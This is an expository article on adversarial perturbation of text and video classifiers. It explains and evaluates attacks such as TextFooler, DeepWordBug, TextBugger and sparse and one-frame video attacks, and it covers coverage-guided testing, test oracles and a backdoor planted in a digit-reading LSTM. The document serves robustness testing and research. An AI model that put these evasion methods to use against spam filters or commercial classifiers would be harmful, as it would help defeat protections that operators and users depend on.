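# Using Adversarial Perturbation to Expose Untested Behaviour in Text and Video Classifiers

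## Text and video classifiers and what a clean test set leaves untested

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Text classifiers sort film reviews into positive and negative, or messages into spam and not spam. Video classifiers label the action in a clip, such as skiing or typing. Most are now neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers (weights) fitted to labelled examples, not from rules a programmer wrote. Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on clean test data, which are unaltered examples held out from training. A network can score well on this data and still change its label when someone replaces one word with a synonym or adds faint noise to a few frames.

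Researchers use small changes of this kind, called perturbations, to trigger behaviour that the test data never did. They have also proposed coverage metrics, which measure how much of a network a set of tests exercises, but they disagree about whether higher coverage means more failures found. Much of the work specific to text and video concerns recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state from step to step.

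### How a recurrent network labels a text

Networks work on numbers, so the first layer of a text classifier replaces each word with a vector. The recurrent layer takes these vectors in order. At step $t$ it combines the current word $x_t$ with the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, the vector it produced one step earlier, and outputs a new hidden state $h_t$. A simple recurrent network is hard to train on long sequences, because the error signal that training sends back through the steps tends to shrink away or blow up. Long short-term memory (LSTM), whose central ideas date from the 1990s according to *xLSTM* (2024), deals with this by adding a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and three gates that control it. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks*, define every gate from the same input, the previous hidden state and the current word joined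 end to end. With $u_t$ for that joined vector, the forget gate, input gate and output gate are:

$$
f_t = \sigma(W_f u_t + b_f), \qquad i_t = \sigma(W_i u_t + b_i), \qquad o_t = \sigma(W_o u_t + b_o)
$$

The layer also computes some new content from the same vector, $n_t = \tanh(W_c u_t + b_c)$. The gates then decide how the old cell state and the new content mix:

$$
c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * n_t
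$$

The hidden state is a filtered copy of the result:

$$
h_t = o_t * \tanh(c_t)
$$

The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are the learned weights. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it into the range −1 to 1, and $*$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Both $h_0$ and $c_0$ are zero vectors.

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state the layer keeps, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content it adds, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state. For example, if one entry of the cell state is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5, and the new content is −0.6, the entry becomes 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the output gate is 0.5, the corresponding entry of the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(0.42), or about 0.20. The layer does this for every entry at every word.

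Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained LSTMs and other recurrent networks on film and business reviews and tracked the hidden state. Individual entries in that state were hard to interpret, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of its variation, and it moved mostly along a line with a positive end and a negative end. These findings suggest how an LSTM would process the review "This movie is awesome. I like it.", which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) used as a probe in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*. "This", "movie" and "is" would barely move the state. "Awesome" would push it towards the positive end, "I" would do little, and "like" would push it further in that direction. After the last word, an output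 layer computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, $w^\top h_T + b$, and labels the review "positive" if the result is above zero.

Handling negation takes more than adding up good and bad words. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied it in a gated recurrent unit, a close relative of the LSTM with fewer gates. The word "not" pushed the hidden state off the line for five to ten steps, during which words such as "awesome" had the opposite of their usual effect. The network classified the negated version of the review correctly.

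### From frames to a label

An LSTM can also process a video if each frame is first converted into a vector. In *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*, Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014) did this with a convolutional network, which detects visual patterns by sliding small filters across a picture. They first trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs. The convolutional network processes each frame separately with the same weights, and the LSTM takes in the resulting features in order. At each frame, an output layer turns the LSTM's hidden state into one probability per label. The system averages those probabilities over the frames of a 16-frame clip, then over overlapping clips from the same video, and picks the most probable label.

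The video model that Huang and colleagues later tested has the same two parts, an image network called VGG16 and an LSTM. It achieves 88.6% accuracy on UCF101, a collection of about 13,000 short clips in 101 classes of human action.

Transformers have since replaced most models of both kinds. A transformer computes the representation of each word, or each patch of video, from its relation to all the others, without passing a state along step by step. Step-by-step processing is hard to run in parallel, which is why, according to *A Universal Action Space for General Behavior Analysis* (2026), combinations of an image network and an LSTM were difficult to scale. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, describe transformers as increasingly dominant in language tasks. In video, a transformer has the best UCF101 result, 99.6%, in *Video Understanding by Design*, a survey by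 Wang, Li and colleagues (2025). *xLSTM* reports revised LSTMs that compete with transformers, but findings about the older LSTM classifiers are now mostly of historical interest.

### What test accuracy measures

Test accuracy is the share of held-out examples that a model labels correctly. It is a good estimate of how often the model will be right on further examples drawn in the same way. The film-review LSTM in Huang and colleagues' experiments scores 86.2%, so it should mislabel about one in seven similar reviews.

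The qualification "drawn in the same way" excludes many inputs. The standard IMDB set holds 50,000 reviews that Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe as highly polarized, so accuracy on it is weak evidence of how a classifier handles lukewarm or mixed reviews. The test also covers only one wording of each review. If ten words in a review each have three usable synonyms, the review has 4^10 variants, or slightly over a million. In video, Wang and colleagues point out that models with near-perfect scores on UCF101 often drop sharply on Something-Something, where the label depends on the order of events and the handling of objects. The transformer that scores 99.6% on UCF101 scores 77.0% on the second version of Something-Something. The two collections have different label lists, so the gap is not a clean measurement, but nobody could have predicted its size from the UCF101 score.

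An average can also hide large differences between classes. On UCF101, Donahue and colleagues' LSTM model had higher average accuracy than a baseline that classified each frame separately, by 0.83 percentage points with colour frames and by 2.91 points with images encoding motion. But in individual classes, its accuracy was 41 points higher on clips of people boxing a punching bag, 16 points lower on clips of the speed bag and 15 points lower on knitting.

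Accuracy is an even weaker guide to what happens inside the network. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo shuffled the words of their test reviews, which destroys phrases such as "not bad", accuracy fell by only about 4%. A model that ignores word order could therefore score within a few points of one that handles negation properly. Most of the evidence in ordinary reviews lies in single words, so a test set of such reviews barely tests how a model handles negation.

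Huang and colleagues trained an LSTM on images of handwritten digits, which it read row by row, and planted a backdoor that made it output a label of the attacker's choosing when an image contained a small pattern of pixels. On clean test images, this network scored 98.7%, against 99.1% for one without the backdoor. On images with the pattern, it output the attacker's label every time. The 0.4-point difference between the clean scores would have given no one reason to suspect a backdoor.

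### Changed inputs and the rule for failure

Tests that go beyond the clean set usually make a small change to an original input, called the seed. Some terms for the results describe how the model responds, and others describe where the change came from. A benign perturbed input is one that the model classifies the same way as the seed. An adversarial input is one that the model misclassifies even though the change was meant to preserve the true label. A natural perturbation is a change that occurs in ordinary use, such as a typing error, a synonym, camera noise or blur. Other perturbations are computed by an attack to make the model fail, often from the model's own gradients. A typing error can therefore produce either a benign or an adversarial input, depending on how the model responds.

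Generated inputs arrive without labels, and paying people to label thousands of them is expensive. Testers therefore need a test oracle, a rule that decides automatically whether an answer counts as a failure. The usual one relies on distance. Huang and colleagues count a changed input $x'$ as a failure when it lies within a radius $r$ of a labelled original $x$ and the model $\varphi$ gives it a different label:

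$$
\lVert x - x' \rVert_2 \le r \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi(x') \neq \varphi(x)
$$

For images and video, the distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. Text has no obvious equivalent, so the distance for film reviews was approximately the share of words changed. The limit was 0.05, which allows about ten changed words in a 200-word review. Four random operations altered the reviews: replacing a word with a synonym, inserting a word, swapping two words and deleting a word.

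The rule as written compares two answers from the same model and does not use the true label. If the model misclassified the seed and the change corrects the answer, the rule records a failure. A companion paper, *testRNN* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), describes the faulty cases as misclassified inputs inside the ball, which would exclude such corrections. The two versions agree whenever the model classifies the seed correctly, so a tester can avoid the discrepancy by discarding the other seeds.

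A more serious weakness is that the oracle uses small distance as a proxy for unchanged meaning. The radius is meant to contain only inputs that a person could not tell apart. That is plausible for faint noise on an image, but not for text, where a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Deleting "not" from "This movie is not awesome" in a 100-word review changes only 1% of the text, well inside the limit. A model that then switched from negative to positive might well be right, but the oracle would count the switch as an error. Huang and colleagues state that all four of their operations preserve the meaning of the text, but random deletion does not guarantee this.

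The rule also excludes inputs that should keep the seed's label. A full paraphrase keeps the meaning but falls outside the radius, and so does a video whose picture has shifted by a few pixels, because the shift changes almost every pixel value along an edge. Counts of "adversarial inputs" found with a distance oracle are therefore counts of label changes near a seed. Only human readers or viewers can determine how many of these changes are real mistakes, and some studies of attacks on text did use human judges.

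Huang and colleagues also tested a network that predicts a property of molecules from a string of symbols. One molecule can have several valid strings, so they generated alternative strings for the same molecule and did not need a radius to keep the correct answer the same. Changes to film reviews and videos don't come with an exact guarantee that the correct label stays the same.

### Coverage, and what a test is for

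Software engineers faced the problem of untested behaviour long before neural networks became common. Suppose a banking program charges a fee when the balance is below zero, but every test uses a positive balance. All the tests may pass even though the code for the fee has never run, so a mistake in it would go unnoticed. Code coverage reveals such gaps by measuring the share of a program's statements, branches or paths that the tests have executed. High coverage does not prove a program correct, but code that never ran is certainly untested.

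*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) traces the corresponding metrics for neural networks to this idea. A network has no branches in the ordinary sense. Every word of every review passes through the same LSTM equations, so a single review executes all the code. Researchers instead define conditions on the network's internal values and count how many the tests meet. The best-known metric, neuron coverage, counts the neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. The designer of each metric chooses these conditions, and an unmet condition need not correspond to a fault or to any input that could occur in practice.

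According to Guo and colleagues, coverage-guided test generation is based on the assumption that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes finding errors more likely. Huang and colleagues are more cautious. They think that a coverage metric need not correlate strongly with adversarial inputs, and that its purpose is to produce diverse, natural tests that expose several types of defect. This aim is reasonable, but it makes a metric's value harder to check, because diversity and naturalness then need their own measures.

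Whether a test is good also depends on its purpose. Developers use debug testing to find failures and fix their causes, so it may include inputs that users would rarely submit. Operational testing estimates how reliable a system will be in use, so its inputs must follow the pattern of real use, known as the operational profile. Suppose a debug test generates 10,000 altered reviews and the model fails on 300 of them. That 3% does not estimate the failure rate users will experience, because the reviews were altered to find failures. An operational test, however, may miss a rare and dangerous fault. Accuracy on clean data is closer to an operational estimate, to the extent that the data resemble real use.

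Huang and colleagues classify coverage-guided testing as debug testing, but say its inputs should stay close to realistic ones so that the repairs matter in practice. Both kinds of testing run a finite sample of inputs and can miss failures outside it, unlike verification, which aims to prove that a property holds for every input in a defined set.

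## Attack experiments on text classifiers

Much of the early work on adversarial perturbations dealt with images. An image is a grid of numbers, and an attacker who can compute how the model's score depends on each pixel (the gradient) can shift every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. The result is still an image, and it usually looks the same to a person.

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. An attacker can compute the gradient for a word's vector, but a small step away from the vector for "film" almost always ends at a point that belongs to no word. The attacker has to move to the vector of another real word, which may be far away and mean something else. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that readers can always tell two different texts apart, so an attack on text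 has to preserve something other than appearance, usually the meaning.

### A gradient attack on an LSTM

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) adapted the gradient method to an LSTM that labelled film reviews. The LSTM had a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each represented by 128 numbers. The attack was white-box, meaning the attacker could read the model's weights.

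They first unfolded the network, writing its loop out as a chain with one copy of the layer per word. The ordinary chain rule then gives the derivative $J_i$ of the current label's score with respect to the vector $x_i$ of each word. The signs in $J_i$ tell the attacker which way to move each number to lower that score. Since only real words will do, the attack looks through the dictionary $D$ for the word whose vector lies most nearly in that direction:

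$$
w = \arg\min_{z \in D} \lVert \mathrm{sgn}(x_i - z) - \mathrm{sgn}(J_i) \rVert
$$

A simplified example uses vectors of three numbers instead of 128. The current word is (0.1, 0.4, −0.2) and the derivatives have the signs (−, +, −), so the score falls when the first number rises, the second falls and the third rises. A word at (0.6, −0.3, 0.5) differs from the current word in all three of those directions, so it is a perfect match. The attack substitutes it, runs the model again and moves on to another word if the label has not changed.

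The formula compares only signs, so nothing limits how far the new word lies from the old one. In the review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", the attack replaced "I" with "Excellent", and the LSTM misclassified it.

Papernot and colleagues made the LSTM mislabel all 2,000 of its training reviews by changing an average of 9.18 words per review, in reviews of about 71 words. The LSTM had labelled all of these reviews correctly before the attack, but its accuracy on test reviews was only 78.21%. The experiment showed that gradient-based attacks work against recurrent networks, but it did not produce natural text, and the researchers left preserving grammar and meaning to future work.

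### Misspelling the important words

Attackers often can't see a model's weights. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that needs only the model's output scores. It ranks the words by importance and misspells the top ones.

One way to rank a word is to replace it with an "unknown" marker and measure how far the score drops. Two other rankings use the order in which a recurrent network reads. A word's head score is the change in the output when the network reads that word after the words before it. Its tail score is the output for the word and everything after it, minus the output for only what comes after it. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the tail score is the score of "favorite restaurant" minus the score of "restaurant".

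DeepWordBug then swaps two letters, or substitutes, deletes or inserts one. A person can usually still read the word, but a classifier that works on whole words loses the information in it, because it gives every string outside its dictionary the same "unknown" vector. A misspelling nearly always falls outside the dictionary, since there are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings and a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words.

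Gao and colleagues tested a bidirectional LSTM, limiting the edit distance to 30. The attack using the tail score cut accuracy on spam detection from 96.4% to 25.8%, while misspelling randomly chosen words cut it only to 67.8%. On Yelp reviews, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 34.5%, compared with 95.4% when words were chosen at random. The limit allows a larger share of the words to be changed in short texts. Each substituted letter misspells one word, so 30 edits affect about 16% of an average email in the spam set but nearly three quarters of an average item in AG's News, where accuracy fell from 90.5% to 21.3%.

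*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) added edits that put a space inside a word ("aw ful"), use a look-alike character ("fo0lish") or substitute a word with a similar embedding. The attack keeps whichever edit lowers the score most. With access to the weights of an LSTM that was 90.7% accurate on IMDB, it succeeded on 86.7% of reviews by changing 6.9% of the words. A black-box version succeeded on 100% of IMDB reviews against Amazon's and Microsoft's commercial sentiment services, and on 70.1% against Google's.

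Li and colleagues found that running the altered reviews through a spelling checker before classification reduced the attack's success rate to 20.8% against Amazon, 32.2% against Microsoft and 22.2% against Google. But the checker undid fewer than 10% of the word substitutions, because most of the substituted words were correctly spelled.

### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, replaces whole words and is also black-box. It first scores each word $w_i$ of a text $X$ by deleting it and measuring how far the model's score for the correct label $y$ falls:

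$$
I(w_i) = F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus w_i})
$$

If the deletion changes the label, the attack adds the rise in the new label's score. It skips common function words such as "the" and takes the others in order of importance. For each one it does the following:

1. It collects up to 50 of the nearest words in a set of vectors built to place synonyms close together. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, must exceed 0.7.
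2. It drops candidates with a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the result with the text before that replacement, using a sentence encoder (a separate network that turns whole sentences into vectors). It discards candidates that fall below a similarity threshold.
4. It runs the target model on the rest. If any candidate changes the label, it picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score most and goes on to the next word.

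One of the sentences Jin and colleagues attacked was "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." They print it before and after the attack but not the steps between, so the scores and rejected candidates here are invented. Suppose the LSTM scores "negative" at 0.90. Deleting "contrived" lowers the score to 0.60, deleting "totally" to 0.75 and deleting "situations" to 0.80, so these words have importance 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10.

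The attack starts with "contrived". The candidates are "engineered", "artificial" and "contrivance", and the part-of-speech check removes the last. "Engineered" gives a score of 0.70 and "artificial" 0.78. Neither changes the label, so the attack keeps "engineered", which has the lower score. Replacing "totally" with "fully" lowers the score to 0.57. For "situations", "circumstances" gives 0.44 and "predicaments" 0.41. Both are below 0.5, which makes the label positive, so the attack chooses by similarity and takes "circumstances". A person would still call the resulting sentence negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality."

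Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 test examples from each of several datasets. The classifiers they attacked included an LSTM and BERT, a transformer trained first on a large body of text and then on the labelled task.

| Test set | LSTM accuracy, before → after | Words changed | BERT accuracy, before → after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews (MR) | 80.7% → 3.1% | 14.9% | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% |
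| IMDB film reviews | 89.8% → 0.3% | 5.1% | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 96.0% → 2.1% | 10.6% | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% |
| AG's News topics | 91.3% → 3.8% | 18.6% | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Fake news detection | 94.0% → 16.4% | 10.1% | 97.8% → 19.3% | 11.7% |

BERT was slightly more robust than the LSTM, but the difference was too small to matter to an attacker. Much of the attack's effect came from ranking words by importance. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in the one-sentence reviews but chose their positions at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Most of the failures were also specific to one model. BERT correctly labelled 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled the LSTM.

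### Attacks on newer language models

Researchers still use these attacks. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) compares defences for language models using TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS, another black-box attack, and describes all three as widely recognised for this purpose. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) identifies a limitation of TextFooler and of BERT-ATTACK, which uses a language model to propose words that fit the context. Both attacks rely on an outside source of candidate words and are not explicitly optimised to exploit a particular target's weaknesses. A low success rate for either attack may therefore overstate the target's robustness.

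Language models can also write the attacks. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) used them to generate altered texts to attack GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B in four sensitive classification tasks. The texts reportedly read naturally but caused errors in both models and in others not used in the attack. This suggests that size and broad training had not removed the vulnerability. However, both targets date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models at the end of 2026.

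Success rates from different papers are not always comparable. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025), which applies TextFooler to newer models, divides the number of successful attacks by the total number of test examples. Other papers divide by the number of examples that the model classified correctly before the attack. For the same experiment with the LSTM on IMDB, the first method gives 89.5% and the second gives 99.7%.

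### Do the changed texts keep their correct labels?

Like the distance oracle, these success rates count label changes, and only people can tell how many of those are real mistakes. Morris and colleagues print ten randomly chosen TextFooler attempts on BERT. One changes "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which switched BERT's label to positive. Another changes a story "powerful enough" to grip the audience into one "pompous enough", which switched the label to negative. A reader could defend both switches. The problem persists in *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a test of language models as reviewers of scientific papers, where a sample BERT-ATTACK edit changes "implicit" to "explicit".

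To measure how often this happens, Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler's attacks on BERT and an older synonym attack, GeneticAttack, on an LSTM. They drew 100 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten answers per item from paid online workers. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side and rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the changes preserved the meaning. Both attacks averaged below the pass mark of 4 set by Morris and colleagues, with TextFooler at 3.28 and GeneticAttack at 2.70.

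In 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's, a grammar checker found more errors than in the original text. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Workers shown a shuffled mix of real and TextFooler-altered one-sentence reviews told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Jin and colleagues had judged their own attack much more favourably. They had two people judge each of 100 altered one-sentence reviews. People gave the original and altered versions the same label in 92% of cases, and the similarity rating was 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues attributed some of the difference to the wording of the question, because people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

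The two studies also measured different things, meaning and label agreement. Replacing "thriller" with "comedy" in a glowing review changes its meaning but not its correct label. We therefore can't infer from a meaning score of 3.28 how many of TextFooler's successes were false, and label agreement is closer to what a tester of a sentiment classifier needs to know. Other checks of label agreement suggest that attacks usually preserve the correct label. In a test by Li and colleagues, people correctly labelled 95.5% of 500 original texts and 94.9% of 500 altered ones. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that human accuracy on attacked IMDB reviews was only 2% lower than on the originals. However, IMDB reviews are long enough that people can still judge the sentiment from the rest of the text after a few words change, which is harder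 with a one-sentence review.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, checked labels much more strictly. They used 14 attack methods to build AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered texts for sentiment and several other language tasks. For the word attacks, they generated texts against three transformer models, kept only those that fooled all three, and dropped any with more than 15% of the words changed. Five workers, who had each labelled at least 85% of 20 practice examples correctly, then labelled each remaining text. The researchers kept a text only if at least four of the five chose its original label.

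On sentiment, this filtering cut TextFooler's success rate from 95.38% to 8.97% and TextBugger's from 88.08% to 8.85%. Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the generated texts change the meaning or mislead human readers, but their breakdown doesn't support that. The automatic filters had removed 60–80% of the texts before anyone read them. Of the remainder, about 30–40% failed because the workers disagreed and 20–30% because the workers agreed on a different label. The workers therefore rejected roughly 50–70% of the texts they read, and a clear change of label explains at most half of those rejections. The automatic filter may even have made the sample worse, since a text whose sentiment has really changed should switch the labels of all three models.

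Even on this more cautious reading, a large share of the attacks that passed the automatic filters did not clearly show the model failing. Raw success rates overstate how fragile the models are, though these two studies are not enough to determine exactly by how much.

### What stricter attacks cost

Grammatical errors in adversarial text are easier to reduce than changes in meaning. *A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports attack success rates above 90% with at least 30% fewer grammatical errors than TextFooler, but some of the replacement words were still not synonyms.

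TextFooler succeeds far less often when its changes must preserve meaning. Morris and colleagues asked people which word swaps and sentence changes kept the meaning, and used the answers to set new limits for the attack. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, and every change had to pass a grammar checker. With these limits, the average rating for preserving meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on one-sentence reviews. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp and from 86.6% to 10.6% on the one-sentence reviews.

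They then removed the limits one at a time. Success on IMDB rose to 87.1% without the word limit, 45.0% without the sentence limit, and only 15.0% without the grammar check. Loose synonyms had therefore produced most of TextFooler's success. Under the strict limits, a more thorough search helped little. GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 12.0% of one-sentence reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's, and needed about 4,430 queries per review instead of 27.

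Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the changes must preserve meaning and grammar. This seems right for swaps between close synonyms, but they did not test full paraphrases, so the conclusion doesn't extend to those. Strict limits on meaning and grammar will also reject some harmless changes.

Human filtering leaves fewer texts, but those that remain are still hard for models. A large version of BERT averaged 85.76 on the ordinary benchmark and 33.68 on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa, the best model tested, dropped from 92.67 to 60.86. AdvGLUE consists largely of texts that had already fooled similar models, plus some difficult cases written by people, so its scores do not predict accuracy on altered text in general. Some of the surviving texts are hard for people too. On TextFooler's sentiment examples, a single worker's answer matched the majority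 label only 86% of the time.

How strict an attack's constraints should be depends on its purpose. A spammer can tolerate bad grammar if the message gets through, but a student trying to fool a plagiarism checker can't. In debugging, a clear label matters more than fluency. A misclassified sentence exposes a real fault even if it is clumsy, as long as its correct label is obvious. If the label is doubtful, someone has to read the sentence to decide whether the classifier was wrong, however fluent the sentence is.

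### What a successful attack establishes

A valid adversarial input proves that the model fails on that particular text near the seed, but not that such failures are common. The success rate is the share of seeds for which the search found at least one failure, so it can be very high even when nearly all small changes are harmless. In Li and colleagues' random baseline, changing a random 10% of the words flipped the label of 0.8% of IMDB reviews, whereas TextBugger had a success rate of 86.7% against the same kind of LSTM.

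Attacks are also a poor guide to how much of a model's behaviour remains untested. They use the output score to choose changes, and TextFooler stops at the first wrong label, so a thousand adversarial inputs may all exploit the same weakness. Most DeepWordBug inputs probably do, because nearly every misspelling maps to the same "unknown" vector. TextFooler queried BERT 1,134 times per IMDB review on average, and most of the altered texts it tried were probably benign perturbed inputs, which it discarded without recording their effects inside the network. Coverage metrics are meant to record those effects, but Ren and colleagues found that erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than merely noisy ones.

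## Attack experiments on video classifiers

A video is a sequence of images, so the gradient attack on images works on video with almost no changes. Most of these experiments use a version called I-FGSM, which shifts every pixel slightly, many times, but keeps each pixel within a limit ε of its original value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and ε is usually between 2 and 16.

An attacker can also choose which frames of a video to change. Changing only a few takes less computation and may be harder to see, but the classifier still receives the other frames unchanged. Those frames may be enough to keep the label correct, depending on how the model combines information over time.

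### A sparse attack on a recurrent model

In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) reported what they believed was the first attack on video classifiers. It was a white-box attack on a classifier that combined an image network with a recurrent network.

Let $X$ be a clean video of $T$ frames, $E$ the perturbation, and $E_t$ the part of it that falls in frame $t$. If $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$, the attack looks for the $E$ that minimises

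$$
\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert E_t \rVert_2 \; - \; \log\bigl(1 - p_y(X + E)\bigr)
$$

The second term is 2.30 when the model assigns the correct label a probability of 0.9 and 0.11 when it assigns 0.1, so minimising the term lowers that probability. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the constant λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

The first term is the $\ell_{2,1}$ norm, which adds up the Euclidean length of the perturbation in each frame. Suppose one perturbation has length 4 in a single frame, and another has length 2 in each of four frames. The ordinary Euclidean norm of the whole video is 4 in both cases, but the $\ell_{2,1}$ norm is 4 for the first and 8 for the second. Minimising it therefore favours perturbations concentrated in few frames. Shortening a frame's perturbation by a given amount also reduces the norm by that same amount, however short the perturbation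 already is, so the optimisation reduces it to zero in frames that contribute little.

The norm alone does not fix the number of perturbed frames. To control that, Wei, Zhu and Su added a temporal mask $M$, which is 1 in the frames that the attack may change and 0 in the others:

$$
\lambda \lVert M \cdot E \rVert_{2,1} \; - \; \log\bigl(1 - p_y(X + M \cdot E)\bigr)
$$

Averaging the second term over many videos gives a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on videos the attacker has not seen. A perturbation computed on training videos fooled the model on 95.2% of test videos.

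The main experiment used 40-frame videos from UCF101, and the mask allowed changes only to the first frames. The fooling rate is the share of videos that the model misclassifies after the attack.

| Frames perturbed | Fooling rate | Mean absolute perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The change grew as the number of frames fell, and the score for one frame was nearly 28 times the score for 40. Wei, Zhu and Su print some of the altered frames and call the changes imperceptible, but they report no test with viewers. Using fewer frames also reduced computation time, from 2.85 seconds per optimisation step for 40 frames to 0.09 seconds for one.

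Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, later ran the same attack on the first frame of videos, against their own combination of an image network and an LSTM. The attack fooled the model on 52.8% of UCF101 videos, close to the original 59.7%, but on 95.2% of videos from HMDB51, another human-action dataset. The original figure is therefore a poor guide to how recurrent video models behave on other data.

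### How the error travels

The target network labels each frame as well as the whole video. In one of Wei, Zhu and Su's examples, the attack changed the label of a video of a crawling baby to "playing basketball". The perturbation had faded almost to nothing by the last 20 frames, yet the network mislabelled those frames too. The same thing happened when the mask restricted the attack to the first eight frames and left the other 32 untouched.

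These later errors must come from the recurrent state, because nothing else differs from the clean video at the untouched frames. The image network processes each frame separately, so an untouched frame produces exactly the same vector in both videos.

In an LSTM, an error in the cell state can persist because the forget gate scales the old state, including the error, and carries it forward. Suppose every frame after the eighth is clean, and the gates and new content are the same as they would have been without the attack. With a forget gate of 0.9, about 35% of the error remains after ten more frames and 3% after 32. With a forget gate of 0.99, about 72% remains after 32. In practice, the gates and new content also depend on the altered hidden state, which may prolong the error or help correct it.

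The effect of a perturbation can wear off in later frames. In one of four examples with the eight-frame mask, the network returned to the correct label for the last four frames. Wei, Zhu and Su conclude that perturbations cannot propagate forever, but they do not report how long the errors usually lasted.

Wei, Zhu and Su also compared types of recurrent network, this time perturbing the first 20 frames. Attacks computed on the target model fooled the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) on 100% of videos and a plain recurrent network on 95.2%. Attacks computed on a different model fooled the LSTM and GRU on 92–97% of videos and the plain network on 82–84%. They attribute the difference to the gates in an LSTM or GRU, which help it retain errors as well as useful information over many steps. A plain recurrent network recomputes its whole state at each step and tends to lose both.

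This is plausible, but they did not measure how long errors persisted in each network. Mu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. With seven frames perturbed, all the adversarial videos they computed on an LSTM or GRU also fooled the plain network. Those computed on the plain network with their own attack fooled the LSTM only 41% of the time and the GRU 56%. (The description of their table reverses source and target, but their discussion makes the direction clear.) Mu and colleagues suggest that the plain network was easy to fool because it was less accurate even without an attack, at 65% compared with 73% for the GRU. It remains unclear whether longer memory generally makes a video model easier to fool.

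### One frame can be enough without recurrence

A video classifier without a recurrent state can still be vulnerable to changes in part of a video. Wei, Zhu and Su replaced the recurrent layer with an average over the frames and still fooled the model on 87.3% of videos by perturbing half the frames. In an average, a large enough error in half the frames can outweigh the other half.

The stronger evidence comes from 3D convolutional networks, whose filters slide across time as well as the picture. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) used I-FGSM to attack three of these networks, changing one frame out of 32. They tested 4,000 clips from Kinetics-400, a large dataset of 400 action classes. With ε at 8, the fooling rate was 99% for I3D, 96% for SlowFast and 91% for ir-CSN. With ε at 2, the rates were still 83%, 73% and 60%, respectively.

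In I3D and SlowFast, a frame's vulnerability depended strongly on its position because of the networks' design. I3D's first two layers each use a temporal stride of two, which reduces 32 frames to eight. Each filter in the first layer covers five frames, but its weights are much larger for the fifth (0.10 on average) than for the other four (0.01 to 0.03). Perturbations have the most effect on frames in that fifth position, which occur at every fourth frame of the clip. SlowFast has one branch that reads every frame and another that reads every fourth, and the vulnerable frames are exactly those that both branches read. The early layers of ir-CSN do not skip frames, and its vulnerability was roughly even across the clip.

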